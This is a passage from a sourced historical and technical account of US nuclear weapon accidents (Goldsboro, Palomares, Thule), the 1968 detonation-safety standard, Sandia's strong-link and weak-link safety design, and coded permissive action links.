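Whether Jones was right depends on how easily a ready/safe switch could turn by accident. In the Sandia film, the engineer Charlie Burks cited "30-some incidents" in which one had done so, and said the laboratory was lucky it had not happened in the Goldsboro bombs.

Weaver explains that a small motor drove many of these switches, and any 28-volt supply that touched the right wire could run it. Loose or shorted wires could turn the switch, and so could a crew member who bumped the control or played with it out of boredom. Jones knew of several cases in which weapons had flown with the switch already on "arm". Brodie found it hard to see how anyone could argue that 28 volts would never reach a wire that might be tens of feet long, in an aircraft full of 28-volt equipment. He concluded that Weapon 1 would have produced a nuclear detonation if its switch had turned before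 the aircraft broke up. Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* records that a safety study of the stockpile gave priority to aircraft-delivered weapons partly because ready/safe switch incidents were so frequent.

Burks gave neither the number of switches in service nor the period covered, so the figure of thirty-odd incidents doesn't yield a failure rate. Many of the incidents probably happened in undamaged aircraft, through handling mistakes or wiring faults, and give little direct evidence of how often a break-up would turn the switch. At Goldsboro, two switches went through a break-up and neither armed electrically. A later section covers how to estimate a probability from a near miss like this.

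Jones could make his case without a rate, though. The Pentagon's 1968 standard allowed one premature nuclear detonation per million accidents. For a bomb in Weapon 1's position, with every other step in the sequence complete, meeting that standard meant that stray current could turn the switch in fewer than one break-up in a million. About thirty accidental operations were already on record, so nobody could credibly have promised that.

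### What changed afterwards

Officials had approved a fix for the pin problem in January 1960, a year before the crash. The modification, Alt 197, replaced the arm/safe switch with a new model that kept the low-voltage battery from starting while the switch was on "safe". An accidental fall should then have left the bomb without power, making the pins and their lanyards unnecessary. Neither Goldsboro bomb had received the modification. De Montmollin and Hoagland urged installing it in all the related bombs on airborne alert as quickly as possible, and the unmodified Mark 39s came off alert until technicians had converted them.

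A few weeks later, in March 1961, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, carrying Mark 39s that did have the new switch. Both switches were set to "safe", but the low-voltage batteries in one bomb were activated anyway. The Defense Atomic Support Agency, which handled nuclear weapons matters for the armed services, thought a short circuit in a cable had probably let the generator's pulse bypass the switch when the bomb hit the ground. The bomb was still several steps from detonation, but the new protection had already failed. Jones would later fear that a short circuit could defeat the old switch too.

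Alt 197 also did not prevent stray current from turning the switch itself. Sandia addressed this only after 1968, with strong links, which do not respond to ordinary aircraft power.

Airborne alert flights continued after the accident. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits President Kennedy with cutting back Strategic Air Command's alert activity and ordering coded locks for nuclear weapons, but the command was flying 12 airborne alert sorties a day by late 1962 and continued the practice until 1968. Sagan found that the command's official history, written in 1988, omitted the Goldsboro accident and described the alert operation as free of incidents until 1966, when a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares.

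## Palomares and Thule: crashes that scattered plutonium

The military case for airborne alert was that Soviet missiles could destroy parked aircraft within minutes of the first warning, but could not hit bombers already spread over the Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Arctic. A bomber in the air carrying complete weapons could turn towards its targets as soon as the order came. A 1958 Joint Chiefs paper, published by the National Security Archive, stated that part of the Strategic Air Command must stay continually on alert and fully armed. This was "always" in Sagan's strict sense, and sealed-pit weapons had made it easier.

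The command normally flew 12 flights a day, but more than 60 a day during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Each flight lasted about 24 hours, so in normal times roughly a dozen bombers were aloft at any moment, each carrying two to four hydrogen bombs. At about 4,400 flights a year, a crash rate of one in 10,000 would mean losing an armed bomber about every two years. The actual rate was similar, with three such crashes in seven years, at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule.

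A day-long flight also meant refuelling in the air, with the bomber and a tanker flying a few metres apart. The command already knew that the two aircraft could collide. The Department of Defense list includes a collision over Kentucky in October 1959, when a B-52 carrying two nuclear weapons struck its tanker and eight men died. One of the weapons partly burned, but neither released any radioactive material.

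### Palomares, January 1966

On 17 January 1966, a B-52 on airborne alert collided with a KC-135 tanker during a refuelling rendezvous over the coast of south-eastern Spain, killing seven of the eleven men aboard the two aircraft. About 250 tons of debris and four B28 hydrogen bombs fell on and around the village of Palomares, according to *Nuclear Waste* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, on contamination left abroad during the Cold War.

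Searchers soon found three of the bombs on land. The first lay about 900 feet from the beach, slightly damaged but not leaking. The second had come down in a small valley without a working parachute, and its high explosive had detonated, leaving a crater more than 20 feet across. The high explosive in the third, found in a ravine on the edge of the village, had also detonated. The National Security Archive says the high explosive went off in three bombs, but GAO and the Defense Department both say two, and GAO's bomb-by-bomb account is hard to reconcile with a third detonation.

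The fourth bomb had fallen into the Mediterranean. Francisco Simó, the skipper of a fishing boat, had seen it come down and was certain where it had landed. *Palomares, 60 años del accidente radiactivo y de una limpieza pendiente* (2026), an anniversary report by Spain's public broadcaster, RTVE, gives him much of the credit for the discovery. The research submersible Alvin located the bomb in mid-March, but a lifting line broke and the bomb slid further down the slope. The Navy raised it, intact, on 7 April, 80 days after the crash. The slide probably explains why GAO gives the depth as 2,550 feet, which fits the place where Alvin found the bomb, while Ketterer (2026), in *Palomares*, gives 2,850, which fits the place where the Navy recovered it.

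The US government would neither confirm nor deny that nuclear weapons were involved, and the Spanish government did not want the subject discussed. Air Force press officers told reporters that searchers had still not found "the thing that is not a bomb". Fifty days after the crash, with the bomb still on the seabed, Spain's information minister, Manuel Fraga, and the American ambassador swam at a local beach to show that the water was safe.

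### The clean-up

According to GAO, the two explosions spread about 9 kilograms of plutonium, uranium and americium oxides over 2.3 square kilometres. Spanish reports, including RTVE's, often describe all 9 kilograms as plutonium, while The Local reports about 3 kilograms of plutonium. The Local's figure is consistent with GAO's total if uranium made up most of the rest.

Spain had no limits for plutonium in soil, because it had no nuclear weapons or plutonium plants. American and Spanish officials negotiated limits on the spot, and on 28 February they agreed to treat the soil according to the readings of a portable radiation detector:

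- at 60,000 counts per minute or more, scrape the soil up and ship it out of Spain;
- between 10,000 and 60,000, wash it, or dig it up and rake it;
- below 10,000, water it where practical.

The top threshold corresponds to roughly half a milligram of plutonium per square metre. According to Diario de Almería's *Palomares cumple 60 años con el plutonio aún bajo tierra* (2026), Spain's nuclear board wanted in the negotiation to remove soil at fairly low contamination levels, but the US Air Force pushed the thresholds up, which made the cleanup smaller and cheaper.

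Crews ploughed and watered 285 acres, burned 3,700 truckloads of vegetation and sent about 4,800 barrels, holding 1,400 tons of soil and plants, to a federal nuclear site in South Carolina. Officials had considered burying the waste in a pit at Palomares, but did not want to leave a "monument" to the accident. The soil in the barrels came from only about five of the 386 acres that crews had surveyed. On the rest, the plutonium stayed in the ground. Plutonium's alpha particles can't pass through even a thin layer of earth, so ploughing lowers a detector's reading without removing any plutonium. It does make the dust less likely to blow about and reach people's lungs, which was the immediate danger. But it also mixes a surface film into a much larger volume of soil, and Spain now has about 50,000 cubic metres of contaminated soil, some 60 times the volume removed in 1966.

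### Sixty years of monitoring

Three days before they settled the thresholds, the American and Spanish nuclear authorities set up a joint research programme through an exchange of letters known as the Hall-Otero agreement. The programme's scientists would study how plutonium moved through the soil and how much of it villagers absorbed and excreted. According to The Local, the United States paid €314,000 a year towards the tests until 2010, and more than 1,000 residents had regular blood tests.

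José Ignacio Domínguez, the lawyer for the environmental group Ecologistas en Acción, told RTVE that the agreement stayed secret until 2009 and turned the village into "an open-air laboratory". He added that two Spanish National Court judges, dissenting in a case his group had brought, thought scientists had done research on people without their consent.

The medical results have been reassuring but limited. In Europa Press' *La descontaminación de Palomares (Almería), 60 años después* (2026), Ciemat, the Spanish research centre that monitors the site, reports that 23 people took part in its voluntary programme in 2025. Their urine contained no plutonium above the detection limit, lung measurements found no americium, and doctors found no illness they could attribute directly to the contamination. The results are good evidence that the participants had not inhaled much plutonium, but 23 volunteers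 are far too few to show whether cancer rates in the village have risen slightly. Domínguez says that the authorities have not allowed an epidemiological study that could show this.

He also says residents could receive the equivalent of 200 chest X-rays a year. That equals 20 millisieverts, which he believes is the legal maximum at Palomares, but nobody has measured such a dose there. Spain has restricted the use of land that would give a person more than 1 millisievert a year, the European limit for public exposure. A European Commission team thought the likely effect on the public was very small.

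The land at Palomares is a bigger problem. Farmers built terraces and irrigation ponds on contaminated ground in the 1980s and 1990s, and planners reclassified some of it for development. Ciemat's surveys, the last in 2007–2009, found more contamination than expected after the 1966 clean-up, and Ciemat fenced off the worst plots. About 40 hectares remain contaminated. The mayor says the village is safe and its farming and tourism are doing well, but a Spanish diplomat told GAO that growers had trouble selling their produce because of the stigma.

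### The clean-up agreement in 2026

Spain has had a plan for removing the contamination since 2010. Workers would dig under tents kept at low pressure to contain dust, and sort the soil until only about 6,000 cubic metres needed storage. Domínguez estimates that this would cost €31 million and take three years. The obstacle is that, according to Ciemat, Spain has no repository authorised to take the remaining soil.

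In October 2015 the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, and the Spanish foreign minister, José Manuel García-Margallo, signed a statement of intent to negotiate a binding agreement under which Spain would clean the land and the United States would take the soil to the Nevada desert for disposal. The statement had no legal force, and the two governments never reached the agreement. Joe Biden and the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, revived the subject in May 2023, again without result. According to Hablando en Plata's *Palomares* (2026), there was still no timetable at the sixtieth anniversary of the crash in January 2026.

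The dispute has therefore moved to the Spanish courts. In 2021 the National Court refused to set a deadline for the clean-up. It had also ruled that the nuclear regulator was not responsible for it, without saying who was. A 2022 legal change made the environment ministry responsible. In January 2025 the court agreed to hear a new case against the ministry by Ecologistas en Acción, which wants Spain to clean up now and store the waste until the Americans take it. Tercera Información's *Salvemos Mojácar anuncia contencioso contra el expediente de Palomares* (2026) reports that in June a second local group filed objections with the energy ministry's secretariat and also threatened to sue.

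If Spain stored the waste itself, it could stop waiting for the United States, but it might weaken its claim that the United States should take the waste. That may be why successive Spanish governments have not gone ahead, although the plan would cost little for a nuclear clean-up.

### Thule, January 1968

Two years after Palomares, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 with four hydrogen bombs caught fire near Thule Air Base in north-west Greenland. A crew member had stowed foam cushions beside a heating vent, and hot air from the engines set them alight. Smoke filled the cabin and the aircraft lost electrical power. Six of the seven crew members abandoned the aircraft and survived. The bomber hit the sea ice about seven miles from the runway with the bombs still on board.

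The Defense Department's summary mentions only that fire destroyed all four bombs. Their high explosive also detonated, scattering plutonium and burning fuel over the ice, but there was no nuclear yield. Clean-up crews had to finish before the ice broke up in summer, so they worked through the Arctic winter scraping up blackened snow. In four months they removed 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow, water and wreckage, around six times the volume of soil and vegetation shipped from Palomares. Samples from the surrounding area gave normal readings after the clean-up, but the Defense Department acknowledged that the crash had dispersed an unknown amount of contamination. Some of the plutonium went through the broken ice and remains in the seabed.

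Many of the clean-up workers were Danish civilians from the base, since Greenland was part of Denmark. In the 1980s a number of them blamed the work for cancers and other illnesses, and the Danish government commissioned studies. One found about 40% more cancer among clean-up workers than among people who had worked at the base at other times. The epidemiologists could not conclude that radiation was the cause, because the workers' doses were poorly known and groups of workers can differ in smoking and other habits that affect cancer rates much more than a small dose of plutonium. The Danish government still compensated the workers in 1995.

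The PACT Act of 2022, a US law on veterans' exposure to toxic substances, covers those who took part in the clean-ups at Palomares and Thule. If they develop a cancer on a set list, the government presumes that their service caused it. They do not have to prove their radiation dose, which nobody recorded properly, so the presumption is little evidence of how many of the cancers plutonium caused.

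### Was a bomb lost under the ice?

After the crash, the US military searched the seabed at Thule but did not find everything it was looking for. A BBC story later suggested that only three bombs had been destroyed and that a whole hydrogen bomb might still be missing. The Danish scholar Svend Aage Christensen rejected this claim in a 2009 study for the Danish Institute for International Studies. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the missing object was the "spark plug" of one bomb, a uranium-235 rod from inside the secondary, about the size of a marshal's baton.

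The underwater search can't show which object was missing, because the Americans would have searched for either. The circumstances of the crash support Christensen's account. At Palomares two bombs survived because they fell clear of the aircraft, one of them into deep water. At Thule all four hit the ice at high speed inside the bomber, and a missing bomb would have had to survive an impact and fire that set off the explosive in the other three. A small, dense metal rod could easily have survived and sunk. At Goldsboro, excavators similarly recovered the second bomb's primary but never its secondary.

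Official secrecy has sustained interest in the story. When the State Department released its internal history of the two accidents, it withheld only two passages, both about Thule, one of which concerns the search and clean-up. The Archive's editors suspect that this passage deals with the spark plug, and they find Christensen's case convincing. A lost spark plug could not explode by itself, but it would interest a foreign government that wanted to know how American bombs worked, which is enough to explain both the search and the secrecy.

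### A crash beside the warning radar

The bomber was near Thule because the base had one of the radars that would give the first warning of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. If headquarters in Nebraska lost contact with the radar, it would not know whether a cable had failed or a missile had hit. The Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 flying over the base around the clock so that its crew could report what had happened.

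In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan described how a nuclear detonation at Thule would have looked from Strategic Air Command headquarters in Nebraska. The explosion would have knocked out the radar and its communications, and destroyed the bomber whose crew was supposed to explain the silence. The Air Force's sensors for nuclear explosions might also have reported a detonation. American planners expected a Soviet first strike to begin in much this way. The patrol was meant to prevent a failure at Thule from being misread, but it created a new way for that to happen. The radar and the bomber appeared to be independent sources of information, but one accident could remove both.

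Fred Iklé, who later became Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, thought that a nuclear explosion at Thule would have brought the country very close to an accidental nuclear war. That would have required two steps, the first less likely than the second. One of the four bombs would have had to produce a large nuclear yield, although the conventional explosive in all four went off without producing one. Commanders would then have had to mistake a single explosion for an attack. The other warning radars, in Alaska and England, would have shown no missiles, and the crew had reported the fire and were trying to land at the base. That report might not have reached commanders in Nebraska in time to explain the explosion. Even a brief misreading could have led them to raise the alert level, and Soviet commanders would have noticed.

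### Six explosions without a nuclear yield

The Defense Department's list contains six crashes of B-52s carrying nuclear weapons, counting the collision over Kentucky.

| Crash | Bombs aboard | High explosive detonated | Wide contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 1959 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Goldsboro, 1961 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Yuba City, 1961 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Cumberland, Maryland, 1964 | 2 | 0 | No |
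| Palomares, 1966 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Thule, 1968 | 4 | 4 | Yes |

By the end of 1965, the explosive had not detonated in any of the eight bombs in this record, including the one that buried itself in a field near Goldsboro. In the next two crashes, it detonated in six of eight bombs. The earlier crashes did not show that the explosive in a modern bomb would usually survive, because nothing in the design was meant to stop a hard impact or a fire from detonating it. The outcome depended on how fast the bomb hit, what it landed on and whether its parachute opened.

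Six sets of explosives detonated at Palomares and Thule, and none produced a nuclear explosion, which was the aim of converting the B28 to a one-point-safe design. By the arithmetic used for the laboratory tests, however, six detonations are only enough to establish with 95% confidence that the chance of a nuclear yield in each was below about 39%. The performance of the arming switches is harder to judge. Reese credits devices of this kind with preventing the Palomares bombs from arming, but Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer who later campaigned for safer weapons, thought the danger at Palomares had been similar to that at Goldsboro.

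Bombs had no comparable protection against spreading plutonium. The removable capsule had provided some, because a bomb without its capsule held only natural uranium, which is weakly radioactive. Once sealed pits replaced the capsule, the only way to prevent dispersal was to keep bombs out of crashes, until insensitive explosives became available in the 1970s.

### The end of airborne alert

After Palomares, Robert McNamara proposed stopping the flights. The Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs objected, and the two sides settled on four bombers a day, one of which would watch over Thule. The 1968 crash happened on the Thule mission, the one the command most wanted to keep, after the programme had shrunk to a third of its former size. The flights with nuclear weapons ended that year. The two accidents also prompted the review that produced the 1968 standard for accidental detonation.

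The Defense Department later gave three reasons for ending airborne alert: the accidents, especially Palomares and Thule; the rising cost of keeping bombers in the air; and the arrival of intercontinental missiles that could survive an attack and launch quickly. The last two reasons already applied in 1966, when McNamara failed to end the flights, so the Thule crash probably decided the timing. But the missiles made it much easier for the military to agree, because they could provide the prompt retaliation that "always" required, and airborne alert no longer added enough to justify the risk of another accident like Palomares.

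Part of the bomber force stayed on alert on the ground, armed and ready to take off. This removed the danger of mid-air collisions and break-ups but left the danger of fire. In December 1964 a B-58 bomber had slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana during an alert exercise and caught fire, burning parts of all five nuclear weapons on board.

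## Strong links, weak links and the 1968 safety standard

In March 1968, less than two months after the Thule crash and a month before he issued his rule on one-point safety, Carl Walske set a limit on the chance that an accident would fire a warhead through its own circuits. Sandia's engineers then found they could not show that the existing circuits met the limit. By 1972 they had worked out a different way to build the circuits.

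### One in a million of what?

Until then each weapon's military characteristics set its own limit. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history of the laboratory's work on safety, security and control, gives a typical example adapted from the requirements for the W66 anti-missile warhead. The probability that a random component failure would cause a premature nuclear detonation during storage, transport, handling or maintenance could not exceed one in a million. The requirement did not specify whether this limit applied per weapon, per year or to the whole stockpile.

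Walske worried that someone could reasonably read the limit in a politically damaging way. If the one-in-a-million limit applied to each weapon, the permitted risk for a stockpile of about 10,000 weapons was 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in 100. No official could have defended that figure. Sandia's engineers told him they had meant one in a million per accident for each weapon involved.

Agencies also disagreed about whether to count the chance of an accident. According to Weaver, some included it when they calculated the chance of a nuclear yield, while others assumed the accident had happened. Suppose a weapon has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in an accident and a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a nuclear yield if it is. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, which meets the limit. An agency that assumed the accident would get one in a thousand, which is a thousand times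 the limit.

The letter Walske sent on 14 March 1968 put separate limits on everyday conditions and accidents. It covers a premature nuclear detonation due to component malfunctions, when the warhead has received no input signals except specified ones, such as those used to monitor it. Before launch or, for a bomb, before the pre-arming signal, the probability must not exceed:

- one in a billion per warhead lifetime, in normal storage and operational environments;
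- one in a million per warhead exposure or accident, in abnormal environments.

For missile warheads, the letter added a looser limit of one in 10,000 for the period between launch and the final arming signal. The standard doesn't cover a person who sends the arming signal by mistake or without permission.

By Stevens's figures, the permitted risk for 10,000 weapons in normal conditions fell from one in 100 to one in 100,000, a level he thought probably acceptable. Accidents add to that risk. Six B-52 crashes between 1959 and 1968 involved 16 bombs. If each bomb had just met the new accident limit, together they would have added a risk of 16 in a million, more than the one in 100,000 permitted for 10,000 weapons over their lifetimes in normal conditions. Those bombs predated the standard, so their real risk was probably higher.

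Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, presents the criteria as a reaction to accidents, mainly those at Palomares and Thule. Stevens dates the start of the discussions to 1967, so Thule can at most have sped them up. Walske's letter also passed on an assurance, based on informal talks, that the new standards would not make weapons slower or more expensive to develop. The assurance assumed that existing parts were about as safe as their designers believed.

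### What fire did to the circuits

In July 1968 Sandia set up a nuclear safety department under Stevens. He understood that he had about half a dozen staff and two years to find an improvement measured "in orders of magnitude", or the department would be disbanded. He was never sure that his vice president, Jack Howard, meant this as an ultimatum. Stan Spray led the group that burned, baked and crushed weapon components to see how they failed.

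Earlier safety analyses had relied on assumptions about such failures, such as that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud (Plummer and Greenwood, *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, 1998). Analysts used these assumptions to build large probability tables and fault trees (diagrams of the combinations of failures that could lead to a detonation).

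Spray's group found that neither assumption was safe. A short to ground could damage other parts and make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict. According to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*, the group also found that the fibreglass in a circuit board could change from an insulator into a conductor when it charred, and that the solder in a heat-sensitive fuse, which was supposed to melt and cut the current, could flow back into place and reconnect the wires. Weaver adds that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact, and that impacts or stray signals could force switches closed.

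These tests showed what could happen to a burning bomb of the old type, but not how likely it was to fire. They also showed that even sophisticated probability calculations were unreliable, because they depended on the wreckage preventing the bomb from firing. Plummer and Greenwood describe the mistake as "expecting the accident to manufacture" the safety device.

The old models also covered only one hazard at a time. When the B-58 slid off its icy taxiway in Indiana in 1964, its weapons went from extreme cold to a fuel fire, a combination their designers had not planned for. According to Donnell's *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011), Sandia concluded that designers should assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may come together, or one after another in the worst possible order.

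Spray's group displayed the damaged hardware in a "burned board room" for Sandia's managers and visiting officials. Physical evidence mattered because argument alone had already failed. Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's Livermore site, had called for reform in 1965, but managers withdrew his paper and told him to replace its generalities with specific cases. He rewrote it, but his department manager, Bob Peurifoy, still declined to publish it because the evidence did not support the conclusions. Yet Peurifoy already wanted safing devices that would not respond to ordinary aircraft power.

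### Isolation and the unique signal

This work led to Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), an approach that makes a small part of the weapon predictable in an accident and assumes the worst about the rest.

The exclusion region is a small part of the weapon that contains the components needed to fire the detonators. Metal barriers enclose it and keep out electrical energy, much as a car body shields its passengers from lightning. Sandia calls this principle isolation. Plummer and Greenwood point out that a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but useless, since some energy has to get in to fire it. The strong link therefore serves as a door in the barrier.

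A strong link is mechanical because metal parts behave more predictably than electronics in a crash. It has a driver, usually a solenoid or motor; a mechanism that responds only to the right pattern; a part that opens or closes the path for energy; and a monitor that reports its position. In the first strong links, the path ran through electrical contacts. A strong link must keep the path blocked through vibration, shock, fire and strong electromagnetic fields, up to specified limits.

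A strong link operates only on a unique signal, a pattern of pulses that is extremely unlikely to occur by accident, whereas ordinary aircraft power could turn the old ready/safe switch. Sandia calls this principle incompatibility. The pattern often has 24 steps, each working one of two drivers. A source that chose between the drivers at random, with equal odds, would produce the right sequence once in 2²⁴ tries, or about one in 17 million. But accidental signals are not always random. A damaged wire that repeatedly makes and breaks contact may produce a steady rhythm, so a simple alternating pattern would be a poor choice at any length. Engineers therefore check each pattern against the signals that normal use and accidents might produce.

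Two further rules make an accidental match less likely. The weapon does not store the pattern, which reaches it only when the crew deliberately arms it. Most strong links also allow only one attempt. A wrong pulse locks the mechanism in the safe position, and later pulses can neither move it forward nor reset it, so repeated stray pulses can't eventually release it.

A typical weapon has two strong links with different patterns. In the first generation, one opened on a signal of human intent and the other on a signal matching a proper flight path. This directly addressed the Goldsboro accident, because an accidental fall can't supply the crew's signal.

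### Following a warhead through a fuel fire

No barrier or strong link survives every fire. The third principle, inoperability, requires that the weapon be unable to detonate by the time they fail. Designers choose a part that is essential for detonation, called the weak link, and build it to fail early and permanently. It is often the capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators, made with a material that melts at a fairly low temperature.

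Wolfgang describes an imaginary warhead with an ordinary safety switch, two strong links and a weak link. In his example, a truck carrying the warhead crashes and brings down a power line.

1. The impact wrecks the ordinary safety switch. Its job is to provide protection in normal conditions, so the designers do not count on it after a crash.
2. The power line touches the warhead, and current gets into the outer wiring. The barrier and the two strong links keep it out of the exclusion region. If the current moves a strong link's driver, it produces the wrong pattern and the mechanism locks.
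3. Fuel from the truck catches fire, at perhaps 1,000°C. Insulation chars and circuit boards outside the exclusion region begin to conduct, so the current may take almost any path there.
4. Heat works its way inward and melts the material in the capacitor. The weapon can no longer store the energy that its detonators need.
5. The strong links soften and may fail. Current may now enter the exclusion region, but the capacitor can't hold a charge.

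By Donnell's definition, safety is assured if the energy that could fire the weapon stays isolated until the weapon is irreversibly inoperable. Between steps 4 and 5, safety stops depending on the strong links and starts depending on the weak link. If the strong links failed first, the warhead would still be able to fire for a time, with nothing reliable keeping the current out.

Engineers call this the "thermal race", and Wolfgang compares it to asking whether a steel padlock or an ice cream bar will melt first. The comparison makes the result look more certain than it is because it leaves out the path of the heat. A jet of flame on one side of a warhead may heat a strong link for some time before much heat reaches a capacitor on the other side. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that in the first generation the capacitor was not always close to the strong links, so a local hot spot could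 damage a strong link before the capacitor had permanently failed.

A later Livermore design put the weak link inside the strong link. Its detonators can set off the main explosive only through a small explosive pellet, which stays rotated out of line until arming. The pellet is also the weak link, the part that fails in a fire, so the weak link and the strong link heat up together.

Even if the weak link fails before the strong link, a fire can still burn or detonate the main explosive. If the explosive detonates, protection against a nuclear yield depends on the core being one-point safe, and nothing in ENDS prevents the explosive from scattering plutonium. As of 2011, no design requirement covered accidents that set off the explosive at several points, although designers had to assess the possibility.

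### Why two strong links make one in a million

*Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), the report of the panel that reviewed weapon safety for Congress, states that analysis and tests gave confidence that a single strong link would fail to isolate a warhead less than once in a thousand times across a very broad range of accidents. If two strong links fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is Walske's limit for an accident. In normal conditions, the ordinary safety switch reduces the chance by another factor of a thousand, to one in a billion.

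| Situation in Wolfgang's example | Protection the designers count on | Claimed chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and transport | Ordinary switch and two strong links | 1 in a billion |
| Crash with stray electricity | Two strong links | 1 in a million |
| Crash with a long fire | Weak link, once it has failed | Within 1 in a million if it fails before the strong links |

Splitting the requirement between two devices makes it much easier to support with evidence. Showing one in a million directly would take three million clean tests, but two devices need about 3,000 each. Even 3,000 is a lot for parts that a test may destroy, so engineers also have to rely on physical reasoning about how the parts fail.

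As with any switches in series, the two links' failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the links fail independently. If the same cause defeated both links in one of every 100 failures, the chance of losing both would be about one in 100,000, ten times the limit. Testing strong links separately would not reveal such a shared cause.

Designers try to make the two strong links fail for different reasons by giving them different mechanisms and signals. Ideally, each would also pass energy in a different way and have its own weak link, but Plummer and Greenwood say this was not always possible because space was limited and few suitable weak links were available. In the first generation, both strong links had electrical contacts. High voltage can jump across open contacts, so a lightning strike strong enough to cross one pair might cross both. A later design avoids this by passing energy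 through a transformer that works only when the strong links move magnetic pieces into place.

Energy might also bypass the strong links. The detonator cables must run from the firing set through the barrier to the explosive. If a crash tore the firing set away, stray current could enter the exposed cables without passing through a strong link in the firing set. Livermore's pellet design addressed this with a barrier at the detonator itself, and two types of weapon used this design.

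Testing therefore has to look for shared causes of failure and ways around the strong links, as well as weak parts. The laboratories use computer models of heat, impact and electricity, and check them with physical tests on components and larger assemblies. Engineers use fault trees to identify single failures, and sometimes pairs of failures, that could defeat the design. They mark the parts involved as safety-critical, which brings tighter control over design changes and manufacturing. They also continue to take weapons from the stockpile to test for ageing. A separately funded group at Sandia reviews each design and lists where it departs from the safety principles, rather than passing or failing it.

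Engineers can test whether a capacitor melts before a strong link softens, so there is good reason to think that an ENDS weapon is much safer than earlier weapons. These tests give less support to the exact figure of one in a million, which Drell and colleagues thought nobody could confirm for every kind of accident.

### What ENDS costs the "always" side

Walske's definitions had already settled part of the always/never dilemma by requiring a weapon to be safe in both normal and abnormal environments but fully reliable only in normal ones. Designers can therefore let a warhead in a burning aircraft permanently lose its ability to fire. The military loses a weapon that might still have worked, which is a small loss in peacetime but a larger one if bases are under attack.

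The weak link must still survive normal conditions, or a hot but ordinary journey may disable the weapon. But if it is too tough, it may outlast a strong link in a fire. Designers have to set its failure point between these limits and make sure that decades of storage do not move it outside them.

The strong links must also move for the weapon to work, so they can cause it to fail. If each strong link failed to open once in 1,000 times, an illustrative figure, two would account for about two-fifths of the failures the laboratories generally allow for the whole weapon, which is one dud in 200. Because only one attempt is allowed, an error in sending the correct signal would also lock the weapon, just as a stray current would.

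The armed services had long objected to safety devices on grounds of reliability. In the late 1950s, Sandia proposed switches that would arm missile warheads only after sensing the forces of flight, and the Army replied that another switch would reduce reliability. According to the National Security Archive, Sandia's staff called these devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers bluntly told them that the Air Force had no personnel who goofed off.

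Plummer and Greenwood say that engineers simplified the second generation of strong links partly to make them more reliable and cheaper to build. Strong links are still intricate. Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks* describes one for the W76-1, a modernised submarine missile warhead, that has 250 pieces of 180 different kinds. Workers assemble it by hand, sometimes with tweezers under a microscope. Marcus Craig, the manager in charge, says the challenge is to provide the required safety "without affecting reliability". Public sources do not give a measured dud rate for strong links, so it is hard to say how far his team has succeeded.

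Safety features could also make a weapon larger and heavier. Sandia's Project Crescent, a study of a "super-safe" bomb that began in 1968, tried to protect both the explosive and the firing circuit by surrounding them with a hard case. This would have made the bomb several inches wider and correspondingly heavier, which Stevens thought the Air Force would probably not accept. The project's pulse-operated safety switch was more successful and became an early demonstration of the ENDS approach, but it required new equipment in the aircraft to send the pulses.

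Drell and colleagues judged ENDS "relatively simple and inexpensive". It entered the stockpile in 1977, but some older weapons without it stayed on alert until 1990, sixteen years after Sandia formally warned about them. Adding it to an existing design could be difficult because many older firing systems had no room for strong links.

The unique signal does not have to be secret, because its purpose is to keep out stray currents. Anyone with access to the cockpit equipment could send it, so preventing unauthorised use required a different kind of lock.

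## Locks and codes against unauthorised use

*US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005), an MIT student paper, distinguishes safety features, which prevent disasters in accidents, from control features, which prevent deliberate misuse. A strong link is mainly a safety feature. Engineers can study the signals a fire might generate and choose a different one to operate the link, but a thief can examine the device and look for a way round it, so a control feature needs a secret code.

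### What a coded lock does

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded switch that interrupts a weapon's arming circuits until someone enters the right code. Engineers place it deep inside the weapon, so that bypassing it would mean taking the weapon apart, and in later types tampering disables the weapon. Entering the code only allows the normal arming steps to begin, and the crew still needs a separate, authenticated order to carry them out.

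| Type | Code length | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Early combination locks | 3 digits, later 5 | Later versions let two people each hold part of the code |
| A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles, worked from a portable unit |
| B | 4 digits | Control from the cockpit; later models limited the number of tries |
| C | 6 digits | Longer code with limited tries |
| D | 6 digits | Several codes, so that one message could unlock a chosen group of weapons; training and disabling codes |
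| F | 12 digits | Disables the weapon after too many wrong codes |

A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, so a thief with enough time could try them all. According to Schlosser's *Command and Control*, an early version gave each of two custodians half of such a code. Each custodian then had only 100 possibilities left to try, so splitting the code gave little protection unless the lock also limited the number of tries.

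However, limiting the number of tries can also lock out a legitimate crew, and a weapon that disables itself has to go back to the factory. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew under stress mistypes one attempt in ten. With a single try allowed, one weapon in ten would disable itself. With three tries, one in a thousand would, if the mistakes are independent, while a thief guessing at a six-digit code would succeed only three times in a million. A longer code therefore lets designers allow more tries without helping a thief much. Extra tries don't help a crew that has received the wrong code.

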